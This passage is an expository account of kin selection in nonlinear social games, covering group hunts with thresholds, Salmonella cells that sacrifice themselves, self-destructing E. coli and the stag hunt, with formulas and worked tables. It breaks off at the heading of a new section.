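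For individuals with one gene copy, let x_g be 1 if individual g carries the helping gene and 0 otherwise, and let x_S be 1 only if everyone in the set S carries it. The average of x_g over the population, x̄, is the gene's frequency. The collective relatedness of S to g is

r_(S,g) = E[x_S(x_g − x̄)] / E[x̄(1 − x̄)],

where E is the long-run average when mutation is very rare. It measures how much more often than average g carries the gene when all of S do. If S contains only one individual, this is a form of ordinary pairwise relatedness.

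They then split each individual's fitness into parts c_(S,g), each of which arises only if all of S carry the gene. In the game where two helpers suffice, a helper gets −1 through its own action, 3 from each pair that it forms with a helping co-player, and −3 if all three help. Selection favours the gene if

Σ c_(S,g) r_(S,g) > 0,

where the sum covers every set S and every individual g. "Favours" here means that a single mutant helper is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a single mutant defector is to take over a population of helpers.

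Collective relatedness is hard to calculate when selection is strong. If the game has only a small effect on fitness, one can calculate it from the family trees that would arise without selection. The shorter the total length of the branches connecting a set of individuals, the more likely they are to carry the same gene. A population of 20 still has more than a million possible sets, but most sets never interact and many others are equivalent by symmetry. Allen and colleagues showed that when types differ only slightly in behaviour, only single-member sets contribute, leaving the usual sum of individual effects weighted by pairwise relatedness.

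### Siblings who must act together

Haldane joked about one man jumping into a river to save relatives. Allen and colleagues asked what happens if he needs his siblings' help to save another sibling. In their model, m full siblings, each carrying two copies of every gene, can rescue one more. The rescue has a benefit of b and succeeds only if all m take part. Each helper bears a cost of c/m, so the total cost is c.

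If helpers lose fitness whether or not the others join in, selection favours helping when b > 2c, for any number of helpers. Two siblings may sacrifice themselves together if they save more than four others, and three if they save more than six. The result also holds if a partial effort brings a partial benefit.

It may seem odd that the need for more partners makes no difference. A version with one gene copy per individual, in which each sibling inherits the gene of either parent at random, helps to explain it. If p is the frequency of the helping gene, helpers increase when

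b[p + 2^(1−m)(1/2 − p)] > c.

The first term in the brackets comes from families in which both parents carry the gene. The second comes from families in which only one does, where all m siblings inherit it with probability 2^(−m). The sibling in danger then carries it with probability one half, which is above the population average when helpers are rare and below it when they are common. Over the gene's whole rise from rare to common, the second term cancels out and the first averages one half, so the condition becomes b > 2c.

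The number of partners does affect whether helping can start. With b = 3c, selection favours a gene for helping only above a frequency of 17 per cent if two siblings must act together, and 28 per cent if three must. Below that threshold, selection acts against the gene, so chance must first make it more common. Allen and colleagues' condition compares takeover by helpers with takeover by non-helpers, but meeting it does not guarantee that rare helpers increase.

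*Hamilton's rule in finite populations and synergistic interactions* (2016) shows that a synergistic two-player game is equivalent to an additive one, and needs no higher-order coefficients, when selection is weak, mutation is rare and the population is not too large. Wild and West's rule, which credits each partner with half the bonus, has the same additive form.

Siblings might also check that enough others will take part before helping, as some bacteria do by sensing how many neighbours are present. No effort is then wasted, and the benefit needed is smaller. The benefit needed also depends on whether the helping gene is dominant. The table gives the value that b/c must exceed.

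| Siblings who must help | Helping recessive | No dominance | Helping dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.50 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.29 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.15 |

The ratio approaches 1 as the number of helpers grows. If many siblings all carry the gene, their parents probably have several copies of it between them, which makes the sibling in danger almost as likely to carry it as the helpers are.

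Group size has the opposite effect when the siblings produce a public good for themselves. In an earlier version of the work, Allen, Khwaja and colleagues (2023) considered a game in which each sibling that helps loses c, and each of the m siblings gains b only if all of them help. Without dominance, b must exceed 1.33c for two siblings and 1.55c for three, and the threshold approaches 2c in large families. The threshold rises because a helper loses c even when another sibling does not help, which happens more often in larger families.

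## A group hunt that needs a minimum number of hunters

In a hunt for large prey, the first few hunters may achieve little and the next few a great deal. The geometric benefit curve used for diminishing returns also covers this case if λ is above 1, because each helper then adds more to every member's benefit than the previous one. The whole group still shares the benefit, and each helper still bears a cost γ.

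### Returns that grow with every helper

The inclusive gain from switching is still −γ + [1 + κ(n − 1)]βλ^k, but it now rises with the number of helping co-players, k. The gain function therefore rises with z and can cross zero only from negative to positive. Peña and colleagues show that three outcomes are possible:

- Helping dominates if γ/β is at most 1 + κ(n − 1).
- Defection dominates if γ/β is at least λ^(n−1)[1 + κ(n − 1)].
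- Between these two values the game is bistable.

The formula for z* is the same as with diminishing returns, but helping now spreads only if its level is already above the threshold z*. In one example, n = 20, λ = 1.25 and γ/β = 15. If β is 1, the first helper adds 1 to each member's benefit and the twentieth adds about 69.

| κ | Equivalent cost among strangers | Helping co-players needed before a switch pays | Threshold z* |
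|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 13 | 0.61 |
| 0.25 | 2.6 | 5 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 0.98 | 0 | none: helping dominates |

A population of helpers is stable even among strangers, because a member that stops helping saves 15 but loses 69 of its own benefit. Relatedness matters for getting helping started. A lone helper loses 15 and produces 1 for itself and 19 for the others. Among strangers, only the 1 counts towards the helper's genetic success. With relatedness κ, the contribution is worth 1 + 19κ, which exceeds 15 when κ is above 14/19, or about 0.74. At lower values, helping is favoured only if enough others already help. Each additional helper raises the value of the next contribution by a quarter, and fewer are needed when relatedness is higher.

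These thresholds apply to slight changes in the probability of helping. Individuals that always help can spread despite them if relatives live together in whole families. Suppose a quarter of all groups consist of twenty kin and the rest of twenty strangers, which makes pairwise relatedness 0.25. A rare helper then receives a benefit of 343 in a group of kin and 1 in a group of strangers. The average is about 86, well above the cost of 15, so helping spreads even when it starts out rare.

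### The pivotal hunter

Returns increase most abruptly in a threshold game, where every member receives a benefit B if at least τ members help, and nothing otherwise. A player's switch to helping then makes a difference only if exactly τ − 1 of its co-players help. Such a player is pivotal. Its direct gain is B − γ and its co-players together gain (n − 1)B. A player that is not pivotal loses γ and does nothing for anyone. The general formula that Peña and colleagues give for benefits shared by all becomes

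G(z) = −γ + [1 + κ(n − 1)]B × C(n−1, τ−1) z^(τ−1) (1 − z)^(n−τ).

The part after the multiplication sign is the probability of being pivotal. Selection favours more helping when this probability exceeds γ/(B[1 + κ(n − 1)]).

With τ = 1 this is the volunteer's dilemma, in which a player among defectors is always pivotal. With any higher threshold, a lone hunter cannot make the hunt succeed, so G(0) = −γ. Relatedness doesn't change this, because it multiplies the benefit of a successful hunt and a lone hunter produces none. Slight increases in helping therefore cannot spread from zero, even among clones.

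If all n members must help, each of them is pivotal when everyone helps, and full helping is stable as long as γ is less than [1 + κ(n − 1)]B. If τ lies between 1 and n, nobody is pivotal when everyone helps, so the gain is −γ, as it is when nobody helps. Helping can then persist only at an intermediate level, and only if the gain function is positive at its peak, where z = (τ − 1)/(n − 1).

Helping is hardest to sustain when the hunt needs an intermediate number of hunters. For a group of eight, the table shows the highest possible probability that a hunter is pivotal, and whether strangers can sustain helping when its cost is a third of the benefit.

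| Helpers needed (τ) | Highest probability of being pivotal | Can strangers sustain helping? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 8 | 100% | Yes |
| 2 or 7 | 40% | Yes |
| 3 or 6 | 32% | No |
| 4 or 5 | 29% | No |

De Jaegher (2020), in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, found the same pattern for well-mixed populations: when helping is costly enough, more of it evolves at low and high thresholds than at intermediate ones. A little relatedness can be enough to sustain helping once it is common, as κ = 0.02 is in the last row.

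If nobody hunts at first, it takes a larger mutation for hunting to spread. For example, suppose that groups consist of eight clones, five of whom must hunt for the group to succeed, with B = 3 and γ = 1. If each clone hunts 1 per cent of the time, five or more hunt together about once in 180 million attempts, so almost all their effort is wasted. If each hunts half the time, they succeed in 36 per cent of attempts, and the average member gains 1.09 at an average cost of 0.5. Mutants that hunt more than about 36 per cent of the time can invade a population of defectors. If all eight always hunt, they succeed every time, and each member's net payoff is 2.

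The barrier at zero also depends on the assumption that a lone hunter produces nothing. If a lone hunter gave each group member a benefit worth more than an eighth of the hunter's cost, perhaps by catching small game, slight increases in helping could spread among clones. The barrier can also be avoided if helpers bear no cost when too few take part, as in the threshold games from economics that Peña and colleagues discuss in their work on unrelated players. In these games, if the threshold is below n and B exceeds the cost, even unrelated players reach a stable mixture of helpers and defectors from any mixed starting point.

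### Eight hunters and their kin

Kristensen and colleagues used a threshold game to study how humans came to cooperate with strangers. In their main example, a group of eight needs five hunters to surround and kill an animal, and all eight share the meat. A hunter gets 2 if the hunt succeeds and −1 if it fails, while a member who stays behind gets 3 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. These payoffs match the game just described, with B = 3 and γ = 1. Each individual either always hunts or never does, so predicting the outcome requires the higher-order relatedness described for groups of three.

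Groups form one member at a time, starting from someone chosen at random. Kristensen and colleagues compared three versions of the process:

- **Leader driven.** The first member recruits all the others. Kristensen and colleagues took this idea from the foraging bands of the Nambikwara people in Brazil.
- **Members recruit.** A randomly chosen current member recruits the next one.
- **Members attract.** Members attract kin and the group attracts strangers, as in the earlier example with groups of three.

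In each version, the homophily level h is the expected share of recruits who are kin of someone already in the group. As before, kin share the gene by descent and so behave alike.

Whether a rare type can invade depends on how many members of its family are in the group. A rare hunter succeeds only if at least five group members, itself included, belong to its family. It gains 2 from success and loses 1 from failure, so it must succeed more than a third of the time to invade. A rare defector in a population of hunters gets 3 instead of 2 if its family has at most three members in the group. If the family has four or more, too few hunters remain and the defector gets nothing. Defectors therefore fail to invade if their family has four or more members in the group more than a third of the time.

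When members recruit, these conditions and the one for persistence give three critical levels of homophily:

| Homophily h | Pairwise relatedness | What changes above this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.04 | Helpers can persist alongside defectors |
| 0.53 | 0.27 | Defectors can no longer invade a population of helpers |
| 0.61 | 0.35 | Helpers can invade a population of defectors |

When relatedness is between 0.53 and 0.61, a population of all helpers and a population of all defectors are both stable. Four defectors from one family are enough to make a hunt fail, but it takes five helpers from one family to make a hunt succeed among defectors. Established helpers can therefore resist defectors at a lower relatedness than helpers need to invade a population of defectors.

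Helpers can invade at a lower level, about 0.49, if a leader does all the recruiting. Kristensen and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a stranger who joins under a leader can't recruit anyone. In the other two versions, the stranger can bring in its own kin, who may all be defectors. The difference grows with group size. In a very large group, the leader's family keeps a fixed share of the places, but when members recruit, even the largest family's share shrinks towards zero.

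Larger groups need more kin grouping in all three versions when half the members must hunt. Raising the threshold makes it harder for helpers to invade but protects them once they are established, since a smaller family of defectors is enough to spoil the hunt. Replacing the sudden threshold with a steep S-shaped benefit curve leaves the pattern unchanged. If the curve is nearly straight, kin grouping still promotes helping, but helpers cannot persist among strangers.

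### Helping after kin grouping declines

Kristensen and colleagues suggest that early humans hunted mostly with kin, which allowed helping to invade, and that helping then survived as groups took in more strangers. The model's outcome depends on the payoffs. In the hunt that needs five people, everyone helps until h falls to 0.53. Defectors then invade and coexist with the helpers, whose share declines as h falls further. Just above h = 0.13, more than half the population still helps. Below 0.13, no mixture is stable and helping disappears.

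Once helping is lost, a small recovery in kin grouping does not bring it back. At h = 0.2, for example, a mixture of helpers and defectors would be stable once established, but a rare helper among defectors almost never has four kin in its group. Helping returns only if h rises above 0.61 or enough helpers arrive together to exceed the unstable threshold.

In a second example, the hunt needs only four people, and each hunter loses 0.5 instead of 1 if it fails. Helping can now survive among strangers. It spreads if more than about 30 per cent of the population helps, and settles at about 47 per cent. Kin grouping is needed only to get helping past the 30 per cent threshold. At 47 per cent, too few others hunt 28 per cent of the time, and a player loses 0.5 by joining. Enough others hunt without the player 43 per cent of the time, and the player loses 1 by joining. In the remaining 29 per cent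 of groups, the player is the fourth hunter needed and gains 2 by joining. These gains offset the losses.

A linear game cannot produce this sequence. Helpers also spread among close relatives in a linear game, but they disappear once relatedness falls below the critical value, however common they have become. The idea that kin selection started human cooperation and nonlinear benefits maintained it predates this model. Kristensen and colleagues add a calculation that covers both steps and allows for associations among more than two group members.

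### How well does this fit human cooperation?

Kristensen and colleagues cite historical evidence that human social networks widened. Before 1.6 million years ago, hominins carried materials about 13 kilometres, roughly the width of a chimpanzee's home range. After 130,000 years ago, materials moved hundreds of kilometres, which suggests exchange beyond the family. They also cite work showing that the returns from hunting typically follow an S-shaped curve as the number of hunters grows. Present-day hunter-gatherers often share meat within hunting groups based on cultural rather than genetic kinship. These findings make a nonlinear game and a decline in kin grouping plausible, but they do not show how closely related the members of an ancestral hunting party were, or whether the payoffs from real hunts fall in the range where helping persists after kin grouping declines.

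Another part of the case comes from laboratory games with money. In a well-known example described in Ohtsuki's *Evolutionary Dynamics of Coordinated Cooperation* (2018), Fischbacher and colleagues asked people in groups of four how much they would contribute to a shared fund for each possible average contribution by the other three. The game was linear, so each unit contributed lost the contributor 0.6 units whatever the others did. Some participants offered nothing in every case, but half offered more when others gave more. Kristensen and colleagues argue that these conditional cooperators follow rules of thumb learned in nonlinear situations, where the best choice does depend on what others do. In other experiments they cite, conditional cooperators tended to believe that their best choice depended on others' contributions, and players in chat logs mistook a linear game for a coordination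 problem.

This evidence supports the claim that people misread linear games, but it is less informative about how cooperation evolved. The model includes only unconditional helpers and defectors, whereas people in the experiments behaved conditionally. Cooperators and free riders coexist, as the model predicts, but other models predict this too.

In Ohtsuki's 2018 model, conditional cooperation can evolve without kinship or nonlinear benefits, as long as players can negotiate and keep to what they announced. Before a single linear game, players announce whether they intend to help, then revise their intentions one at a time, in random order, until nobody wants to change. A player's strategy is the number of other helpers it requires before it will help. In the two-player version, conditional cooperators invade defectors, unconditional cooperators invade conditional ones, and defectors invade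 unconditional cooperators, so all three can persist in cycles. Ohtsuki also found lasting mixtures of the three types in large populations. The model does not allow players to lie about their intentions, which removes much of the temptation to defect.

Researchers have studied repeated interaction and reputation more than any other explanation. There is good evidence that both increase cooperation in groups, but neither easily accounts for help in a single anonymous game. Reputation does so only if people cannot readily tell anonymous encounters from ones that others will hear about, and researchers disagree about whether they can. Kristensen and colleagues find it more plausible that people never evolved the ability to work out the best choice from a payoff function, which is hard even in a simple threshold game. Another possibility is that ancestral humans helped whoever was nearby, usually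 relatives, and that their descendants now help strangers by mistake. On that view, helping strangers reduces fitness, but in the threshold model it need not, because a player whose help often enough decides whether the group reaches the threshold does as well by helping as by defecting.

The account may be weakest on the origin of helping. The model assumes that a mutation turns a defector into a full helper in one step. If willingness to hunt evolved through many slight changes, it could not have spread from zero in this game at any level of kin grouping, unless small efforts already produced some benefit. Real hunting also requires communication and an understanding of roles, and the model does not cover how these abilities evolved.

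Kristensen and colleagues also set the level of kin grouping in advance, although people's preference for hunting with relatives could itself evolve. They suggest the two processes might reinforce each other, since being able to cooperate with strangers would give people more partners and more opportunities to gain. All offspring in the model compete across the whole population. If kin lived together because few people moved away, they would also compete with one another, which could cancel the advantage of helping.

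Clonal inheritance matters as well, because it lets an entire family share the helping gene, whereas human siblings do not all inherit the same variants. Suppose that a hunt needs five people out of eight, and that one copy of a rare gene is enough to make its carrier hunt. In a group of eight full siblings, each of a carrier's seven siblings also has the gene with probability one half, so at least four of them have it half the time. This is more than the required third, so the gene spreads. In a group of eight half-siblings who share one parent, the carrier's gene comes from the shared parent only half the time, so the chance of success falls to one quarter and the gene declines.

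## Benefits that reach only non-helpers or only helpers

In the hunts just described, a member who stays behind eats as much as the hunters. Other kinds of help benefit only part of the group. A bacterium that must burst to release a toxin gets nothing from it, so only cells that hold back can benefit. A carcass may feed only the animals that joined the hunt. Peña and colleagues compared both cases with goods that benefit the whole group.

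Let B_k be the benefit to each recipient when k members help, and let Δ_k = B_(k+1) − B_k be what the next helper adds. Each helper bears a cost γ.

| Who benefits | Helper's payoff a_k | Defector's payoff b_k | Direct gain d_k | Indirect gain e_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | B_(k+1) − γ | B_k | Δ_k − γ | (n − 1)Δ_k |
| Only defectors | −γ | B_k | −γ − B_k | (n − 1 − k)Δ_k |
| Only helpers | B_(k+1) − γ | 0 | B_(k+1) − γ | kΔ_k |

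Relatedness acts only through the indirect gain. When only defectors benefit, this gain is zero if all co-players already help, because no one is left to benefit. Relatedness can therefore start this self-sacrifice but cannot make it universal. When only helpers benefit, the indirect gain is zero if no co-player helps, so relatedness cannot start helping, though it can support it once it is universal.

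### Salmonella cells that die in the gut wall

*Salmonella* Typhimurium, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea, normally grows poorly in the gut because the resident bacteria outcompete it. Some *Salmonella* cells invade the gut tissue and trigger inflammation, which suppresses these competitors. The immune system kills the invading cells in the tissue, and the cells that stayed outside then multiply. ETH Zurich (2008) described this division of labour when announcing a study by Martin Ackermann, Wolf-Dietrich Hardt, Michael Doebeli and colleagues.

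The invaders and the cells that stay behind are genetically identical clones that come to differ by chance. When a cell divides, its molecules split unevenly between the two daughters, and a small imbalance can grow until the daughters behave differently.

This randomness allows the behaviour to evolve. A gene that made every carrier invade would die with its carriers. If each carrier invades only with some probability z, those that stay behind can benefit and pass the gene on. The model's assumption that everyone helps with the same probability describes these cells quite literally, unlike the yeast in the experiments.

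Invading cells use a needle-like apparatus, the type III secretion system 1, to inject proteins into the gut lining. In *The Cost of Virulence*, Sturm, Heinemann and colleagues (2011) measured how much this system slows a cell's growth when no host is present. They grew the bacteria in culture and followed individual cells under a microscope, using a fluorescent protein to identify those that had switched the system on. These cells grew at a rate of about 0.7 per hour and the others at about 1.3, so they took about an hour to double instead of half an hour. Deleting the genes for most of the injected proteins and the parts that deliver them into host cells removed the slow-growing group, but deleting most of the genes for the needle apparatus did not. Making the secreted proteins therefore accounts for at least part of the slower growth.

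Cells with the system switched on grew slowly, but their share rose from under 10 per cent to about 60 per cent late in the growth phase because more and more cells switched it on. Mutants that never switched it on outcompeted normal bacteria in mixed cultures.

### The share of cells that should die

Suppose each death adds the same amount β to every survivor, so that B_k = βk. The cost γ is the number of offspring the dying cell would have left without any help. The inclusive gain from one more death is then

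f_k = −γ − βk + κ(n − 1 − k)β.

On average (n − 1)z co-players die, so the gain function is

G(z) = κ(n − 1)β − γ − (1 + κ)(n − 1)βz.

This falls as z rises. If it is positive at z = 0, self-sacrifice spreads until G(z) reaches zero, at

z* = [κ(n − 1)β − γ]/[(1 + κ)(n − 1)β].

Relatedness depends on how many cells start the infection. Suppose N unrelated founders multiply equally until they have N_o descendants, which then play the game and later compete across the whole population. Each cell has N_o/N − 1 clonemates among its N_o − 1 neighbours, so

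κ = (N_o − N)/(N(N_o − 1)).

Since all the descendants play, n = N_o and κ(n − 1) is the number of clonemates. Self-sacrifice can start if the total benefit to a cell's clonemates exceeds what the cell gives up. The table applies this to a group of 20 cells with γ/β = 5, so one death gives each survivor extra offspring equal to a fifth of the number it would have had without help.

| Founders | Clonemates per cell | κ | Share that dies, z* |
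|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.21 | 0 |

With two founders, a cell's clonemates gain 9β in total from the first death, and the dying cell loses 5β. Selection favours more deaths until about three of the 20 cells die. With four founders, the clonemates gain only 4β, so selection favours no deaths. These figures assume that founders leave equal numbers of descendants. If chance gives some founders more descendants than others, cells are more closely related. For example, when every descendant is equally likely to come from any founder, κ is 1/N, which with two founders is 0.5 instead of 0.47.

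With linear benefits, fewer than half the cells should die even in a clone, because z* is always below κ/(1 + κ), which is at most one half. Each death removes a recipient and makes holding back more rewarding for the rest. Universal self-sacrifice cannot be stable with benefits of any shape. If the other 19 cells in the example die, the last cell's death would help nobody, while holding back gains it 19β and saves the 5β it would otherwise lose.

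Ackermann's team used this linear model, and Peña and colleagues recovered its result from their own framework. They consider kin selection crucial to explaining the behaviour because, in this life cycle, κ is the probability that two cells descend from the same founder.

### Does Salmonella fit the model?

Experiments in mice show the conflict that the model assumes. According to *Rampant Cheating by Pathogens?*, mutants without the secretion system infect mice poorly on their own but outcompete normal bacteria when the two infect a mouse together. Once the mutants have taken over, the population infects new mice poorly. *Impact of horizontal gene transfer on emergence and stability of cooperative virulence* describes how inflammation also favours related gut bacteria, so the benefit extends beyond the species. These results show that inflammation is a public good, but they do not test whether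 the share of invading cells changes with relatedness.

The measured shares of cells with the system switched on are not a direct test either. Sturm and colleagues found a share of 60 per cent in culture, above the linear model's maximum of one half, but no host was present and those cells did not die. In the gut, only some of the cells that switch the system on may invade.

Switching on the virulence system may also benefit the cell itself. In *Bistable Expression of Virulence Genes in Salmonella*, cells with the system on grew at 0.26 doublings per hour in used-up medium, compared with 0.96 for the others. The researchers then grew a mutant without the system at each of these rates and added an antibiotic. The number of living bacteria stayed largely stable for five hours in the slow culture, but only about one in 100,000 survived in the fast one. In a host taking antibiotics, a cell that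 switches the system on may therefore be more likely to survive, at least if it does not invade.

The benefit to the other cells is also more complicated than a fixed βk. *Mouse models for bacterial enteropathogen infections* reports that severe inflammation in mice pretreated with an antibiotic can kill up to 99.999 per cent of the *Salmonella* in the gut's interior. The survivors still gain because they grow better than their competitors afterwards. Besides chance, signals from the host and the resident bacteria help determine when cells switch the system on, and cells switch it off again after invading, according to *The microbiota conditions a gut milieu that selects for wild-type Salmonella Typhimurium*.

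### Sterile workers

Sterile insect workers also produce a benefit that they cannot use for their own reproduction. Peña and colleagues cite a 1998 model by Steven Frank in which each of two relatives either breeds or becomes a sterile helper. Frank's model is the n = 2 case of Peña and colleagues' game, in which each relative should become a worker with probability z* = (κβ − γ)/((1 + κ)β). If κ is 1/2 and a worker adds three times as many offspring to the other's brood as it gives up, z* is 1/9.

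If both become workers, neither has a brood to help with. The risk is small at this probability, about one pair in 81, but the same obstacle explains why not all *Salmonella* cells invade. In a colony where the mother already lays the eggs, all the daughters can be workers because there is always someone to help.

### Self-destruction on demand

Wen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation*, varied the number of founders directly. They used a strain of *Escherichia coli* whose cells kill themselves in the presence of an antibiotic by bursting, which releases an enzyme that breaks the antibiotic down. A second strain neither killed itself nor made the enzyme, but the antibiotic could still kill it.

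A robot spread an equal mixture of the two strains thinly across small wells, so that each received only one or two cells on average. After the cells multiplied, the robot diluted the cultures to a similar density, added the antibiotic and pooled the survivors. In wells with only the self-destructing strain, a few cells survived long enough to benefit from the enzyme and regrow. In wells with both strains, the defectors recovered first and took over, but defectors on their own hardly grew.

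The self-destructing strain became more common when wells received fewer than about 1.5 founders on average, and less common when they received more. Because founders are assigned to wells at random, the two strains share wells more often when the average is higher. With an average of one founder, 24 per cent of wells contain only the self-destructing strain and 15 per cent contain both strains. With an average of two, the figures are 23 and 40 per cent, so defectors have many more opportunities to exploit the self-destructing strain. An average of 1.5 corresponds to a relatedness, r, of about two thirds, if the founders in a well leave equal numbers of descendants.

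This threshold depended on the antibiotic dose. At a higher dose, the self-destructing strain increased even with an average of two founders per well, because the enzyme in mixed wells protected the defectors less. Wen and colleagues describe their result as an extension of group selection theory, but relatedness can also explain it, since a cell in a well with few founders mostly helps its clonemates.

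The experiment shows that costly self-destruction can spread when groups have few enough founders. It does not test the predicted z*, because the researchers built in the response to the antibiotic and did not let the probability of dying evolve. The survivors in the pure wells illustrate why that probability must stay below one.

### Goods that only helpers can use

Some wild chimpanzees hunt colobus monkeys in groups. Those that hunt do better than those that do not, but no chimpanzee gains by hunting alone. Van Cleve and Lehmann (2013), in *Stochastic stability and the evolution of coordination in spatially structured populations*, use this example to show why both hunting and not hunting can be stable. Peña and colleagues give two more examples, ant queens that found a nest together and the soil bacterium *Agrobacterium tumefaciens*. The bacterium carries a small ring of DNA that makes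 an infected plant produce food that only bacteria with the same ring can eat.

With linear benefits, the gain function is

G(z) = β − γ + (1 + κ)(n − 1)βz.

This equals β − γ at z = 0, whatever the relatedness. A lone helper may produce something for itself, but its relatives cannot use it unless they help too. If β is below γ, slight increases in helping cannot spread from zero even among clones. The group hunt that needed several hunters had the same barrier, but there the reason was that a lone hunter produced nothing.

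In a group of five with β = 1 and γ = 3, each helper nets 2 if everyone helps, so full helping is stable even among strangers. Helping spreads if its level exceeds 0.5 among strangers, 0.33 when κ = 0.5, and 0.25 among clones. As in the group hunt, a mutant that always helps can avoid this threshold. It receives 1 + 4r on average and loses 3, so it can invade a population of defectors when r exceeds 0.5.

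Excluding defectors from the benefit makes helping easier to establish among strangers, but it also reduces the effect of relatedness. In the earlier example with 20 players, γ/β = 15 and returns that rise by a quarter with each helper, helping is favoured among strangers when the probability of helping is above 0.61 if everyone shares the benefit, or above 0.29 if only helpers do. A relatedness of 0.5 lowers the first threshold to 0.08 but the second only to 0.21, because few relatives can use what a helper provides when helping is rare.

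Relatedness can also make full helping stable where unrelated players would abandon it. If the cost in the group of five is 6 instead of 3, a helper among helpers receives 5 and has a net loss of 1. If it stopped helping, it would avoid that loss, but each of its four co-players would lose 1. Full helping is therefore stable against slight reductions in helping if κ is above 1/4.

However, everyone has a net loss of 1 and would be better off if nobody helped. A mutant that never helps gets 0 and can invade, however closely related the group members are. In this kind of game, strangers abandon full helping only if the cost exceeds the benefit each helper gets when all help. So whenever full helping depends on relatedness for its stability, helpers have a net loss and a mutant that never helps can invade. Relatedness then protects helping only against mutants that help slightly less.

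### Two stable levels, one of them partial

When returns are linear, restricting the benefit to defectors can produce coexistence, and restricting it to helpers can produce bistability. If returns are curved, the effects of the curvature and the restriction can oppose each other. This may produce bistable coexistence, in which no helping and partial helping are both stable.

In one example, only defectors can use the good, and each helper adds a quarter more than the one before (λ = 1.25). With n = 20, β = 1, γ/β = 15 and κ = 0.6, the inclusive gain from one more act of self-sacrifice is −3.6 when nobody else helps. It is 3.9 when nine others help, because the tenth helper adds much more for each survivor than the first. When all 19 others help, it is about −289, because nobody is left to benefit and the helper misses the combined benefit of the other 19 sacrifices.

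The gains therefore change sign twice, and relatedness determines whether helping can persist.

| κ | Level above which helping spreads | Stable level of helping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0 or 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 0.06 | 0 or 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.69 |

Partial self-sacrifice first becomes stable when κ is about 0.55, at a level of about a third. A small rise in relatedness can therefore make a substantial level of helping possible where none was stable before. But helping does not arise by itself at that point, because the population must first get past the lower threshold. The first sacrifice is favoured, and helping spreads from zero, only when κ exceeds 15/19 (about 0.79).

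*Salmonella* may be such a case. Peña and colleagues note that inflammation in Ackermann's data seems to rise more than proportionally with expression of the virulence factors. If so, the linear formula for z* would leave out a possible barrier to the evolution of self-sacrifice.

The other combination is a good that only helpers can use, with diminishing returns. A hunt may work this way if only hunters eat and each additional hunter contributes less. The first few helpers make joining more worthwhile, because a new helper's contribution then benefits more relatives. Later helpers benefit still more relatives but add very little for each. With n = 20, λ = 0.7, γ/β = 3.5 and κ = 0.8, the inclusive gain is −2.5β for a lone helper, 0.11β when five others help and −0.15β when all the others do.

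Peña and colleagues used these two sets of values to compare the relatedness needed for some stable level of helping, depending on who benefits.

| Who benefits | Diminishing returns (λ = 0.7, γ/β = 3.5) | Increasing returns (λ = 1.25, γ/β = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.13 | 0 |
| Only defectors | just over 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Only helpers | 0.70 | 0 |

With diminishing returns, the first two values differ only because a first helper also receives β itself if the good is open to all. In both cases, it gives β to each of the 19 others. The value for helpers-only goods is large because each member receives only 3.33β even if all 20 help, which is less than the cost of 3.5β. Relatedness can therefore only make helping stable against slight changes.

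The stable partial level of helping that relatedness maintains is therefore another trap. Among clones, it is about 0.6 and leaves the average member 0.13β worse off than if nobody helped. Self-sacrifice with increasing returns also produces bistable coexistence, but at κ = 0.7 its stable level of 0.58 raises the average payoff by nearly 12β, even after counting what the dying members lose.

### When relatedness raises the barrier

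In all these games, switching to helping never harms a co-player, so more relatedness cannot make helping harder to establish. Van Cleve and Lehmann studied a game without this property, a version of Rousseau's stag hunt in which two players each hunt either stag or hare. Each gets R if both hunt stag and P if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets S and the hare hunter gets T. Hunting stag together is best for both (R is larger than P), but each player does best by matching its partner.

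Stag hunting spreads if players choose it with a probability above

z* = [P − S + κ(P − T)]/[(1 + κ)(R − S − T + P)].

The table gives this barrier for R = 2, P = 1.5 and S = 0.5, with two values of T.

| κ | Barrier when T = 0.25 | Barrier when T = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Van Cleve and Lehmann interpret T as a measure of how much stag hunters interfere with hare hunters, for example by scaring the hares away. When T is 0.25, a player that switches to stag lowers a hare-hunting partner's payoff by 1.25 and raises a stag-hunting partner's payoff by 1.5. At the barrier for strangers, only 36 per cent of partners hunt stag, so the partner loses 0.25 on average. A relative has more reason than a stranger to avoid causing this loss, so the barrier rises with relatedness.

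When T is 1.25, the switch costs a hare-hunting partner only 0.25. At the barrier for strangers, the partner gains 0.75 on average, so relatedness lowers the barrier. In general, the partner's average gain at that point is T − S, so relatedness raises the barrier when a mismatch is worse for the hare hunter than for the stag hunter. Peña and colleagues find that the same principle explains the results in larger groups, where stag hunting does not always count as help.

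Relatedness can favour stag hunting in the long run even when it raises the barrier. In a finite population, mutation and chance changes in gene frequency eventually carry the population across the barrier in both directions. How long it spends on each side depends on where the barrier is and on how strongly selection resists a crossing. With T = 0.25, raising κ from 0 to 0.5 increases the payoff advantage of the common choice from 1 to 1.63 when everyone hunts hare, and from 1.75 to 2.5 when everyone hunts stag. Van Cleve and Lehmann found that higher relatedness makes a very large population more likely to spend nearly all its time hunting stag, even where hunting hare is the safer choice for a player who knows nothing about its partner.

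Their model also allows κ to be negative, which can happen when neighbours compete intensely. Selection then favours harming neighbours, which a player in this game can do by choosing differently from them. In groups of more than two, this can turn coordination into anti-coordination, where each strategy does better when rare. With five players and T = 0.25, stag hunting increases when rare and decreases when common if κ is below about −0.75, so the population settles at a mixture of the two strategies.

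## Relatives who also compete: helping when offspring stay close to home

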